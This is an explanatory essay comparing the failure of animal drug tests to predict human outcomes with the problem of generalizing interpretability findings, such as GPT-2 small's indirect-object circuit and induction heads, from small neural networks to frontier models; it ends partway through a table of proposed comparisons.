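# What the failure of animal models to predict human drug responses implies for generalizing from small neural networks to large ones

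## Animal models, small neural networks and the comparison between them

An animal model is an animal that scientists study to learn about another species, usually humans. Most new medicines are tested in such animals before any person takes them, and many that help the animals turn out to be ineffective or harmful in patients. Biomedical researchers call this translational failure and have argued about its causes for decades. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a much younger field, now make a similar inference. They work out which internal parts of a small artificial neural network produce some behaviour, and hope that the explanation also applies to the far larger networks behind commercial AI systems. The target is the system researchers ultimately care about, either the human patient or the large network.

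### From the laboratory animal to the approved drug

To show that a molecule causes an effect, researchers have to intervene, for example by giving the drug to some subjects and withholding it from others, deleting a gene, or raising the dose until organs fail, and then examining the tissue. They may not do most of this to people. Green observes in *Animal Models of Human Disease* that researchers use animals instead because they regard them as biologically close enough to humans to support causal inferences and morally distant enough to experiment on. Preclinical research and drug testing use several hundred million animals a year worldwide, about 120 million of them mice and rats.

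In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses medicines. According to *Step 2*, the FDA's guide to preclinical research, studies must provide detailed information on dosing and toxicity before human trials begin. The developer then applies to start those trials, submitting the animal data, manufacturing details, plans for the human studies and findings from any earlier human research. Reviewers have 30 days to respond. The FDA's *Step 3* describes the trials that follow.

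| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Safety and dosage | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Efficacy and side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Benefit to a specific population; rarer side effects | About 25–30% |
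| 4 | Several thousand patients | After approval | Continued safety monitoring | n/a |

Researchers use animal results to adjust the doses in Phase 1. They usually don't know whether the drug helps anyone until Phase 3, because Phase 2 studies are too small to settle the question. After Phase 3, the developer files a marketing application, which needs adequate data from two large controlled trials, and the FDA approves or refuses it. Multiplying the three shares gives an approval rate of six or seven in every hundred drugs that enter human trials. Of the treatments tested in animals, about 5% are approved.

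American law required animal tests from 1938 until an act signed in December 2022 removed the strict requirement. FDA (2026) has since rewritten its regulations to refer to "nonclinical" tests, so that developers may use human cells, organs-on-chips or computer models where appropriate. Animal studies are still allowed and common.

A model organism is a species that laboratories have standardized and that a whole research community shares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) traces the official list to the US National Institutes of Health, which in 2000 named the mouse, the rat, the fruit fly, the zebrafish, the roundworm and a few others. The Wistar Institute had begun standardizing rats in 1906, to reduce variation between animals and make results easier to reproduce. Biologists use model organisms to study life in general, and the species need not have any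 bearing on medicine. For example, thale cress, a small weed, joined the list in 2001.

A disease model is an animal in which researchers have produced a disease, or something resembling it, by surgery, chemicals, grafting or genetic change. A mouse engineered to develop signs of Alzheimer's disease is both a model organism and a disease model, so it can mislead in two ways. Mouse biology may differ from human biology, and the engineered disease may differ from the one that patients get. The biologist Jessica Bolker also distinguished animals that serve as exemplars of a wide class from animals that serve as surrogates for a particular target, a distinction the encyclopedia adopts. A surrogate must meet a stricter requirement, because it has to respond to an intervention as the target would.

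### What a transformer is made of

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Their behaviour depends on their parameters, which are millions, billions or trillions of numbers that start out random and that training adjusts step by step to improve the predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, so even the people who built a model have to investigate it afterwards.

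Inside a transformer, every token position has a running list of numbers called the residual stream. The text passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to the stream twice. Leaving out a rescaling step, and writing h for the stream as it enters a layer:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step consists of several attention heads working in parallel, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Each head computes a "query" at the current position and compares it with a "key" at every position so far. It converts the matches into weights that sum to one, then brings forward a mixture of information from those positions in proportion to their weights. A head attends to a word when the word's position gets a large weight. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms the information at each position separately. Since each component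 only adds to the stream, the final stream equals the initial one plus every component's contribution, and a researcher can isolate one contribution and change it.

A mechanism is the set of internal parts and interactions that produces a given behaviour. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that is enough to reproduce the behaviour on a task. Ablation means removing or overwriting a component's output to see what changes.

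Researchers found many of the best-known mechanisms in small networks, partly because studying them takes less computation. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports typical times of 5 to 10 seconds to trace one sentence through GPT-2 small on ordinary processors, and about a minute for Gemma-2 2B on specialized chips. Gemma-2 2B has about two billion parameters, which is very small by commercial standards. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) looked for circuits in the Pythia suite of open models but left out the two largest, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, to save computation.

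Access is another constraint, because ablation requires a model's parameters. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that closed models, whose makers keep the parameters private, are generally unsuitable for interpretability research. Researchers can also study small networks with a thoroughness that is impractical for large ones. A network that adds two numbers modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible inputs, so a researcher can run them all. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) judges that understanding a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) across all its training text would be prohibitively expensive.

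### A circuit in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has about 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how it performs a task called indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary".

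The team generated such sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. This equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two names' probabilities. It averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. But ranking two names is a lenient test. The model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on the task is 79.7%.

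A person could solve the problem by listing the names, striking out the one that occurs twice and giving the one left over. The circuit of 26 heads does much the same:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and write into the stream that the name has occurred before, and where.
2. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) fetch this information and add it to the queries of the next group, which turns that group's attention away from "John".
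3. Three name mover heads, now attending mostly to "Mary", copy that name to the output.

Previous token heads and induction heads detect the repetition by a second route. Two negative name movers make the right answer less likely, which may limit how confident the model is when it is wrong. Eight backup name movers normally do little or do something else, but they take over the copying when the regular name movers are missing.

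The crudest way to ablate a head is to set its output to zero, but later components may rely on its usual output, and the team found the results noisy. They instead replaced each output with its average over sentences that used the same template with three unrelated names. This average preserves information about the grammar but not about which name appeared twice. When the team did this to every attention head outside the circuit, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Interpretability researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how closely a proposed circuit, run alone, reproduces the behaviour of the whole network.

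To find which connections matter, the researchers run the model on the original sentence but, along one chosen route, substitute a head's output from the three-name sentence. If the logit difference falls, that route was carrying information the task needs. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output this way, one group of heads at a time. Tigges and colleagues use a stronger corruption, "Mary gave a drink to", which reverses the right answer. They then use activations from the corrupted sentence everywhere outside the circuit, and a faithful circuit should still produce "Mary".

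The explanation passes these tests but fails others. When the team ablated all three name movers, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated. A deliberate search for counterexamples found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the full model as much as 3.09 apart, nearly the size of the original effect, so the circuit must be missing something. The explanation also leaves out the MLPs, although the model cannot do the task without those after the first layer. A prediction based on the explanation did hold, which was that a circuit relying on repeated names should make more errors when both names repeat. Adding a sentence that mentioned Mary raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%.

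Wang and colleagues compare their study to work on model organisms, which yields discoveries valuable beyond one species. In Bolker's terms, that makes GPT-2 small an exemplar. Using it to predict what an ablation will do inside a particular frontier model treats it as a surrogate, and the early evidence for that use was mixed. In GPT-2 medium, the next size up, the team again found a small set of heads acting directly on the output, but not all of them attended to the two names.

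### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Suppose a story contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again. A head in an earlier layer, called the previous token head, stores at the position of "Dursley" the information that "Mrs" came just before it. At the second "Mrs", the induction head uses this information to attend to "Dursley" and raise its probability as the next word. The mechanism needs two heads in different layers because the second uses the first one's output, and ordinary one-layer transformers never develop it.

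Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. It must attend to the token that followed the current one last time and make that token more likely to be predicted. They followed 34 transformers through training and saw these heads appear abruptly, as the models became sharply better at using earlier text to predict later text. After the change, models were worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in a passage that had so far contained only "Mrs Dursley", because induction heads favour the name that followed "Mrs" before.

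In small models without MLPs, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of this ability. The team had no ablations for its full-scale models, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters. Its evidence for those models was mainly correlational, along with the similarity between their training curves and those of the small models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later reported ablations in models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, tested on artificial token sequences. Accuracy fell to chance in the two smaller models. The largest lost much of its accuracy but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect in any of the three.

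Finding an induction head does not by itself show what the head is for. In the circuit for John and Mary, the induction heads' output is a pointer to the first "John" rather than a prediction of the next word.

### Two distances

Interpretability researchers work on three kinds of network. A toy-task network is small and learns only an artificial task, such as modular addition. A small language model, such as GPT-2 small, learns from ordinary text and has roughly ten million to a few billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger.

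Toy models make exact results possible. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a modified transformer on a minimal artificial task and proved that its parameters stay within a 19-dimensional region of parameter space throughout training. Three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of the induction head.

A frontier model differs from such a network in both its size and how naturally it was trained. The toy network learned a single task that a researcher designed, whereas the frontier model acquired its mechanisms while learning to predict text of every kind. A network can share one of these features with a frontier model and lack the other. GPT-2 small also learned from ordinary text but is far smaller, while a very large network trained only on modular addition would be similar in size but trained on an artificial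 task. The templated sentences about John and Mary are artificial too, but they are used only to test a mechanism that arose in ordinary training. Even a small language model differs from a frontier model in more than size, since developers usually train deployed models further after the initial training on text.

Similarly, in medicine, a result from a rat with a chemically induced disease has to generalize both to humans and to disease that arises naturally. But the reasons for using a stand-in differ. Most experiments would be unethical to perform on patients, while researchers with the parameters and enough computing power can ablate attention heads in even the largest model.

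Small models can supply what *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) calls possibility proofs, meaning that if a small model can do something, a larger one should be able to do it too. But these proofs concern ability, and two systems can produce the same ability in different ways. Biomedical researchers have traced the failure of animal results to carry over to humans to causes including weak experiments, selective publication, animal diseases that only superficially resemble the human ones, shared pathways that function differently in different species, and doses that do not scale with body weight. Which of these causes have a counterpart between small and large networks, and across which of the two distances does each operate?

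## How often treatments that work in animals work in people

The estimate that about 5% of treatments tested in animals win approval comes from Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*. The study is an umbrella review, meaning a review of existing reviews. The team gathered 122 articles that compared animal and human results, covering 54 diseases and 367 treatments, including drugs, surgery, diets and behavioural therapies. (A short summary attached to the abstract gives 376 treatments, but the abstract itself, the main text and the results table all give 367.)

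For each treatment, the team looked up the first animal study, the first human study and the first randomized controlled trial, which assigns patients to the treatment or a comparison group by chance. They also checked whether the FDA had approved the treatment or British or Swiss medical guidelines recommended it. The main figures cover only the 281 treatments whose first animal experiment was more than ten years old, because newer ones may not have had time to get that far. Of the 281, half reached a human study, 40% reached a randomized trial and 5% were approved. Across all 367 treatments, the shares were 45%, 36% and 4% (14 approvals).

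Treatments took a median of 5 years to go from the first animal study to any human study, 7 years to reach a randomized trial and 10 years to reach approval. These medians exclude treatments that never reached a given stage, so they understate how long a new treatment is likely to take. For 49 treatments, the first animal study on record came after the first human trial, so published animal results cannot have prompted the trial.

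| Disease area | Treatments | Any human study | Randomized trial | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circulatory, including stroke | 166 | 34% | 29% | 1% |
| Mental health | 16 | 50% | 31% | 0% |
| Musculoskeletal | 13 | 100% | 62% | 15% |
| Cancer | 15 | 73% | 47% | 20% |
| All areas | 281 | 50% | 40% | 5% |

More than half of the treatments were for circulatory diseases, and almost none of those were approved. Roughly one in ten of the others was approved, so the overall 5% partly reflects which diseases happened to have reviews. The other disease groups are small, and the 20% approval rate for cancer represents only three approved treatments. Ineichen and colleagues also warn that researchers may be more likely to review translation in fields where something has already translated, which would make the estimate too high. The 5% is a share of all treatments tested in animals, including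 any that didn't help the animals.

*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,257 studies of acute injuries in small animals, mostly rats, published between 1990 and 2010. One in five led to human trials, and from those studies the team traced 83 drugs. Three of the 83 (3.6%) were new drugs that won approval for the injury the animals had. The share rises to 49% if one also counts less clear-cut successes, including approvals in only some countries and approvals for a different condition. All 83 drugs had already reached human trials, so the 3.6% is not comparable with the 5% above. A closer comparison is the 10% of treatments in the umbrella review that won approval after reaching people. Half of the sample's 12 animal studies of progesterone for traumatic brain injury led to human trials, but two large trials, with 882 and 1,195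 patients, found no benefit over a placebo.

### Why 86% agreement and 5% approval can both be true

Ineichen and colleagues also reported 86% agreement between positive results in animals and in people. For each of the 62 treatments with at least five published animal studies, they divided the share of clinical studies that were positive by the share of animal studies that were positive, then pooled the ratios to get 0.86, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.80 to 0.92. (The methods section describes the ratio the other way up, which would put it above one.) Overall, 79% of the animal studies were positive, compared with 62% of the clinical studies and 50% of the randomized trials. In *New study finds that "just 5% of animal-tested drugs" make it to market*, Understanding Animal Research, a group that defends animal experiments, wrongly took the 86% to mean that 86% of positive animal results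 led to positive human trials.

A ratio like this can be high even if animal results predict nothing. If half of the animal studies and half of the clinical studies of each drug are positive, the ratio is a perfect 1, but the animal results can't show which drugs will help patients. In the actual data, the ratio was 0.88 for circulatory diseases, where 1% of treatments were approved, and 0.66 for cancer, where 20% were. The cancer ratio was based on only three treatments, but the contrast shows that a higher ratio doesn't have to come with a higher approval rate.

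The two figures also cover different groups of treatments. The agreement figure includes only treatments that had both animal and clinical studies, while half of those in the approval figure were never tested in people. For the agreement figure, even a small pilot study without a control group could count as positive, based on any outcome and its own authors' conclusions, whereas approval normally requires two large controlled trials. If 100 treatments are tested in animals, 50 might go on to be tested in people, 31 of those might do well in early studies, and 5 might win approval.

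Ineichen and colleagues consider two explanations for the drop after early trials. Valuable treatments may be failing because trials and regulators are strict, or the animal studies and the early trials may both be unreliable. They lean towards the second, partly because treatments such as melatonin for stroke looked good in both kinds of study and still have not become standard care. One of the reviews they collected covered 37 stroke treatments in 209 animal studies, 75 early trials and 50 phase 3 trials, and the benefit shrank at each step.

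Approval can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with animals. Sueur (2026), in *The 5% Problem*, a review of 86 works that cite the 5% figure, lists poor commercial prospects, lack of funding, manufacturing difficulties and badly designed trials. Sueur adds three qualifications:

- The 5% measures a whole pipeline, including the cell tests that often select drugs for animal testing.
- Some of the gap may come from poorly built or poorly reported animal models rather than from differences between species.
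- Predictive value varies with the species, the strain and the design of the model, so no single rate applies to all animal research.

Sueur nevertheless concludes that animals predict human responses poorly. Sueur argues that when a drug fails in people because it is ineffective or toxic, the animal result was misleading, even if other drugs were dropped for commercial reasons. Sueur also argues that if poor animal studies were the main problem, more rigorous ones should translate better, but they report smaller effects instead. The first argument is sound, but the second is inconclusive. If weak studies exaggerate effects, rigorous ones should report smaller effects, and these may be closer to the effects in people. Sueur openly opposes animal experimentation on both ethical and scientific grounds, and classified all 86 works without a second reader.

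Sueur has also argued that selective reporting inflates the 86%, and that the true translation rate is probably 5% or less. But Sueur is treating agreement and approval as the same quantity. Selective reporting could raise or lower the ratio, because it can inflate the share of positive results in animal studies as well as in clinical ones.

### Success rates from 0 to 100%

*Animal to human translation* (Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues, 2019) collected 121 earlier publications on how well animal results translate to people and found success rates from 0 to 100%. The publications often measured different things. Seventy-seven dealt with how the body absorbs, distributes and eliminates a drug, 28 with safety, and only 16 with efficacy or translation in general. Some counted a success when the animal data predicted the human value to within a factor of two, while others used correlations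 or the overlap between confidence intervals.

Results varied widely even among studies of efficacy. For five pancreatitis treatments, 81% of animal studies were positive, compared with 7.7% of human studies. For eight alcohol abuse drugs, the figures were 92% and 74%. Leenaars and colleagues judged the combined record too unreliable to show how well animal results predict human ones, because the publications had a high risk of bias and much of the evidence was old.

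Sensitivity is easy to confuse with positive predictive value. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases in humans that the animal test detects. Positive predictive value is the share of positive animal results that are also positive in humans. A developer deciding whether to trust a promising animal result needs the positive predictive value, which can be low even when the test is good.

### The base-rate calculation

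Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate drugs work in people, and that an animal test is right 80% of the time, both for drugs that work and for drugs that don't.

| | Works in people | Does not work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the animal test | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Fails the animal test | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 230 drugs that pass, or 17%, work in people. The test makes errors at the same rate in both groups, but there are 19 times as many bad drugs for it to be wrong about. In general, if p is the share of candidates that work, s the sensitivity, and c the share of bad candidates that the test correctly rejects:

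positive predictive value = sp / [sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)]

If half of the candidates worked, 80% of those that passed the same test would work. So a high failure rate among drugs that pass does not by itself show that the test is poor. Here, passing the test more than triples the chance that a drug works, from 5% to 17%.

Leenaars and colleagues cite an analysis of 287 drug ingredients tested in rodents, 161 of which caused cancer in the animals. The tests identified 73% of the ingredients that cause cancer in humans (their sensitivity), but only 20% of the positive results, about 32 of the 161, were correct for humans (their positive predictive value). Negative results were correct 90% of the time.

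Testing more candidates does not raise the share of passing drugs that work. With 10,000 drugs instead of 1,000, ten times as many good ones and ten times as many bad ones would pass, so the share would still be 17%. Raising the test's accuracy to 90% would nearly double it, to 32%. *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion with a more general model. It defines predictive validity as the correlation between a test's scores and how useful the candidates are in patients. When good candidates are rare, raising that correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 can increase the share of selected candidates that are good more than testing 10 times as many candidates, and sometimes more than testing 100 times as many. The paper uses antibiotics as a historical example. Around 1930, researchers tried a few hundred compounds in living animals and had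 more success than later programmes that screened about ten million against isolated bacterial targets.

Scannell and colleagues also suggest why poor models stay in use. Once a good model has led to good drugs, as happened with stomach acid, researchers have little reason to look for more. Laboratories keep using the models that have not yet led to a good treatment. If they are right, a failure rate calculated from current research partly reflects which diseases still lack good treatments.

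The same calculation applies to claims about neural networks that researchers screen in a model. Imagine 1,000 proposed explanations of how a frontier model performs various tasks, 50 of them correct. If ablation tests in a small network are right about the frontier model 80% of the time, only 17% of the explanations that pass will be correct. These numbers are illustrative, and a team that starts from a few well-supported explanations will do much better. But how likely a claim is to hold in a large network depends not only on the result in a small one, but also on how plausible the claim was beforehand and how often results from small networks are misleading.

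A second test of the same accuracy would raise the share from 17% to 46% if its errors were independent of the first test's. Results from ten small networks trained on the same artificial task may all be misleading in the same way, and then their agreement would add little evidence.

Interpretability researchers have an advantage over drug developers, who seldom learn about the good drugs they rejected because, as Scannell and colleagues point out, those drugs never reach people. A researcher with access to a large model's parameters can take a sample of the explanations that failed in the small network, test them in the large one, and so measure both kinds of error.

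### Which measures can judge agreement

Measuring how often animal results hold in people also requires deciding when the two agree. In *Evaluating the applicability of replication success metrics in animal-to-human translation*, Huang, Pawel and colleagues (2026) simulated animal and human studies to test nine measures of agreement, most of them designed to check whether a repeated experiment confirms the original. They based the simulation on research into amino acid supplements in pregnancy, where the supplements lowered blood pressure by about 24 mmHg in animals and 4 mmHg in women. They varied the true effects, how much those effects differed between studies, the size of the animal studies and the number of animal studies pooled. No measure was best in all 648 resulting scenarios.

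The simplest measure, the two-trials rule, requires both results to be statistically significant in the beneficial direction, each with a p-value of at most 0.025. The p-value is the probability of a result at least that strong if the treatment did nothing. The rule wrongly indicated success about 6 times in 10,000 when the treatment worked in neither species and effects did not vary between studies. But it often missed real effects when the animal studies were small.

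Another measure pools the animal and human results and tests whether the combined effect is significant. It detected real effects well, but a strong result in one species could hide the lack of an effect in the other. When the treatment had no true benefit in either species but human results varied widely between studies, the measure gave a false positive up to 40% of the time. Averaging a circuit's faithfulness over many small networks and one large one would carry the same risk, since good scores in the small networks could hide a failure in the large one.

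Huang and colleagues recommend using several measures together and choosing them to suit the question. To establish an effect in both species, they favour strict measures such as the two-trials rule. If the human effect matters most, they suggest a weighted sum in which the animal p-value plus twice the human p-value must not exceed 0.05. A treatment with p-values of 0.03 in animals and 0.005 in humans has a sum of 0.04 and passes, although it fails the two-trials rule. If the two values are swapped, the sum is 0.065 and the treatment fails.

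The simulation also showed that if only significant animal results lead to human trials, those results will on average overstate the true effect in animals. Sueur summarizes the study as a warning that replication measures tend to overestimate predictive value. That fits the pooled measure, but several others were conservative. The simulation left out selective publication and treatments that help one species while harming the other. It also addressed only statistical agreement between effects, and two species can show the same effect through different mechanisms.

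These rates do not show why a particular treatment failed. The reviews that Ineichen and colleagues collected add possible causes to those already named, which include selective publication and doses that do not scale with body weight. The test animals may be younger and healthier than the patients, treatment may start sooner in the laboratory than in the hospital, and the human trials may be too small to detect a real benefit.

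## What makes it valid to carry a finding from a model to its target

A drug that seemed to cure mice but failed in patients may never have worked in the mice, may work only in mice, or may work only against something other than the disease that patients have. Researchers separate these possibilities by distinguishing four kinds of validity. The scheme comes from the social sciences, and biomedical researchers use versions of it. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to experiments on large AI models.

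### Four kinds of validity

Statistical validity is whether an estimate from a limited sample is close to the true value. *External validity in translational biomedicine* (Dirnagl, Bannach‐Brown and McCann, 2021) lists low statistical power and uncorrected multiple testing among the threats to it. If a drug does nothing and a team measures 20 independent outcomes in its rats, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. Neural network researchers run a similar risk when they train one model with extra mathematical text and one without, because two training runs differ somewhat by chance even if the extra text has no effect.

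A study has internal validity if the change the researchers made caused the effect they measured. Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga (2018), in *Is it possible to overcome issues of external validity*, cite evidence that unblinded animal studies of stroke, in which the researchers knew which animals had been treated, overstated the benefits of treatment by 13%. In a network, ablating an attention head by setting its output to zero can disrupt later components, which makes the head look more important than it is.

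A study has construct validity if what it manipulates or measures is what the research question is about. Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga point out that researchers usually give experimental multiple sclerosis drugs to animals some days before symptoms begin. Such drugs may work by stopping the disease from starting, which doesn't help patients who already have it. Similarly, privacy researchers want to know how much a language model memorizes from text it sees once during its initial training, but they often test this by training a finished model on the text many times. König and colleagues explain that repetition increases memorization, so the test exaggerates the risk.

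External validity is whether a real effect in one system also holds in another. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* recounts the history of compactin, the first statin, which blocks an enzyme the body needs to make cholesterol. It worked well in mammalian cells but hardly changed rats' blood cholesterol, because their livers compensated by making more of the enzyme. Its developer, Sankyo, nearly dropped it. Compactin later lowered cholesterol in dogs and monkeys, and doctors now prescribe statins widely. In neural network research, König and colleagues cite evidence that conclusions from small models about which training data is best can reverse when other training settings change.

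External validity has to be judged for each finding, not for an animal as a whole. Compactin lowered cholesterol in dogs, as it does in humans, but early researchers who fed cholesterol to dogs did not see the artery disease that rabbits developed. So there is no single answer to whether dogs are a good model of human heart disease, or whether GPT-2 small is a good model of frontier models.

Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga treat construct validity as part of external validity. Green reports that in work on disease models, construct validity usually means that the disease has the same causes in the animal and the patient. Researchers then use it alongside face validity (similar symptoms) and predictive validity (reliable forecasts). The narrower definition used by König and colleagues has the advantage of separating problems with the experiment's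 design from differences between species. The multiple sclerosis drugs could fail in patients even if mice and humans were biologically identical, because the experiment tested prevention instead of treatment.

Improving one kind of validity can damage another. Laboratories standardize their animals' genes, food and housing to reduce random variation, but each laboratory standardizes to its own conditions, so an identical experiment can give a significantly different result elsewhere. For research meant to lead to treatments, Dirnagl and colleagues recommend deliberately varying the conditions, even though this makes results somewhat less precise. A circuit measured on sentences from a few templates carries the same risk, since a measurement that is precise for those templates may be wrong for other phrasings.

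### From a small training recipe to a large one

König and colleagues express external validity as an equation. A training recipe, ψ, is everything developers control when they train a model, including its architecture, data and random seeds. A treatment, a, is a change to the recipe, and y is an outcome such as a test score. The recipe-specific treatment effect is the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it:

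τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

The symbol ∅ means that the recipe is left alone. If ψ′ is a scaled-down version of ψ, it is externally valid for this treatment and outcome when

τ(a, y; ψ′) = τ(a, y; ψ)

Suppose that adding mathematical text raises the score of a 1-billion-parameter model by 6 points but the score of a 90-billion-parameter model by only 1. Even if the small experiment used many training runs, a proper control, and the right treatment and outcome, its result would overestimate the large model's gain by 5 points.

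Experiments on small models can estimate the left side of the second equation to any desired precision, but they never measure the right side. König and colleagues therefore hold that small models alone cannot establish external validity, and that additional experiments at a larger scale are necessary. Training models of several small sizes may reveal a trend, but expecting that trend to continue at larger sizes is an assumption about external validity. If an ability appears only above a certain size, researchers cannot measure it in smaller models.

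The two effects can differ, as long as the difference is predictable. For example, the best learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, usually falls as models grow, and developers can fit that trend and extend it. König and colleagues describe a team that accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. Such predictions work best for a model's average error on ordinary text, and several teams found that they held only while the mix of training data stayed the same. Past successes can support a new extrapolation of the same type, but extrapolations about circuits have a much shorter track record than those about prediction error.

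The equation is also harder to apply to circuits. König and colleagues consider changes to training, whereas interpretability researchers usually alter a trained model. The equation can be written for this case, with ψ as the trained model, a as an ablation and y as the logit difference. Adding mathematical text to the training data is the same treatment at any model size, but "ablate the name mover heads" has no ready meaning in a model with different heads. Researchers must decide which parts of the large model correspond to those heads before the equation can be true or false.

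### Which claims need a surrogate

Bolker (2009), in *Exemplary and Surrogate Models*, gives zebrafish as an exemplar of vertebrates in developmental biology. Rodents serve both as exemplary vertebrates and as surrogates for humans. As surrogates, they have to match human responses to interventions in the processes under study.

Researchers can support a claim about a class of models, such as "transformers trained on text develop induction heads," by examining many models, and a few exceptions would weaken it only slightly. But a single exception refutes a claim about one target, such as "ablating the induction heads in this frontier model will stop it from repeating a password." To predict how a deployed model will respond to a change, researchers need the small network to be a surrogate for that model.

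The later ablations of induction heads showed that all three models tested relied on these heads, which supports the general claim. But only the largest stayed above chance without them, so the smaller ones would have been poor surrogates for predicting the size of the effect in that model. Generalizing to frontier models is particularly risky because they lie at one extreme of the class, while most of the models that researchers have examined closely lie near the other.

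### The extrapolator's circle

To rely on a model, researchers need to know that it responds as the target would, but they use a model because they cannot easily observe the target's response. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries*. In a review of the book, *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott argues that it is unclear what justifies an extrapolation until someone has run the right tests in the target, and unclear what the model is for once they have.

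The philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks built a case against animal testing on similar grounds. As Green recounts, they accept animals as a source of hypotheses about humans but doubt that experiments on animals can support direct causal conclusions about people. They argue that such conclusions require the animal and the human to share the causes of the effect and to have no other differences that influence it. Performing the same function is not enough, because the mechanisms may differ. Pigs and humans both dispose of the chemical phenol, but pigs do so almost entirely by one reaction and humans mainly by another.

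Sharing some mechanisms is not enough either. Suppose a rat and a human both have mechanisms A, B and C, but the rat also has D and the human has E. A drug that acts on the shared mechanisms will have the same effect in both only if A, B and C work independently of D and E. LaFollette and Shanks think such independence is rare, because evolution produces organisms whose parts depend heavily on one another. Their chapter *Causal Disanalogy I* claims only that nobody knows before human tests whether a relevant difference exists, not that animals and humans always respond differently. Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga go further and conclude that species differences will always make extrapolation unreliable.

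The argument is a good reason not to assume similarity by default, but its standard is too high. Patients also differ from one another in ways that affect how drugs work. If any such difference ruled out an inference, a trial in one group of patients could never guide the treatment of another. Doctors make that inference all the time, with more confidence when they know which differences matter.

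### Comparing only the stages that may differ

*Models and mechanisms* sets two tests for any account of animal extrapolation. The account must explain how an inference can be justified despite relevant differences, and how researchers can judge a model's suitability from limited information about the target. Its answer is comparative process tracing, the method Steel develops in the book:

1. Work out the chain of causes in the animal.
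2. Identify the stages at which the animal and the human are likely to differ in ways that would change the outcome.
3. Compare those stages in the two species, preferably late in the chain.

If a model and its target match at a late stage, and any important difference earlier in the chain would have to show up there, researchers don't need to check the earlier stages. The late stage must be a bottleneck, meaning that the earlier stages can influence what follows only through it.

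Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds that grow on food. They caused cancer in rats but generally not in mice, apart from some experiments on infant mice. People exposed to aflatoxins had more cancer, but a controlled experiment on humans would have been unethical, so researchers compared how the three species break the poison down. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second, mice neutralized the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In rats, the remaining poison bound to DNA in the liver. A characteristic mutation followed, and the same mutation appeared in human cells in a dish.

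The rat was therefore the better guide, and researchers could establish this without exposing people to the poison. The human cells also had more of the poison bound to their DNA than the rat cells did, so the rat results may understate the danger to people. Trott notes that cells in a dish may behave differently from cells in a living animal, which weakens that last step.

This breaks the circle because researchers needed only partial facts about humans, which were much easier to obtain than the final answer. But they had to know which step to compare. In the case of compactin, comparing how the drug blocks its enzyme would have missed the important difference, which was how the rat's liver reacted to the blockage. Guala (2010), in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, judged Steel's account the best to date but suggested that some extrapolations may need no process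 tracing. The link between cholesterol and artery disease may be an example. Researchers reproduced it in several species, though not in rats and dogs, before they understood the mechanism.

### Tracing a circuit into a larger model

Consider the claim that a frontier model completes the sentence about John and Mary as GPT-2 small does, by detecting the repeated name, turning attention away from it and copying the other one. Steel's method would suggest comparisons like these:

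| What to compare | Test in the large model | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall behaviour | Mention Mary a second time and count the errors | The model's answers |
| Copying | Check whether the heads that favour "Mary" attend to that name | Attention weights and each head's output |
| Turning attention away | Replace the signal that John is repeated and see whether attention returns to John | Ability to change internal values during a run |
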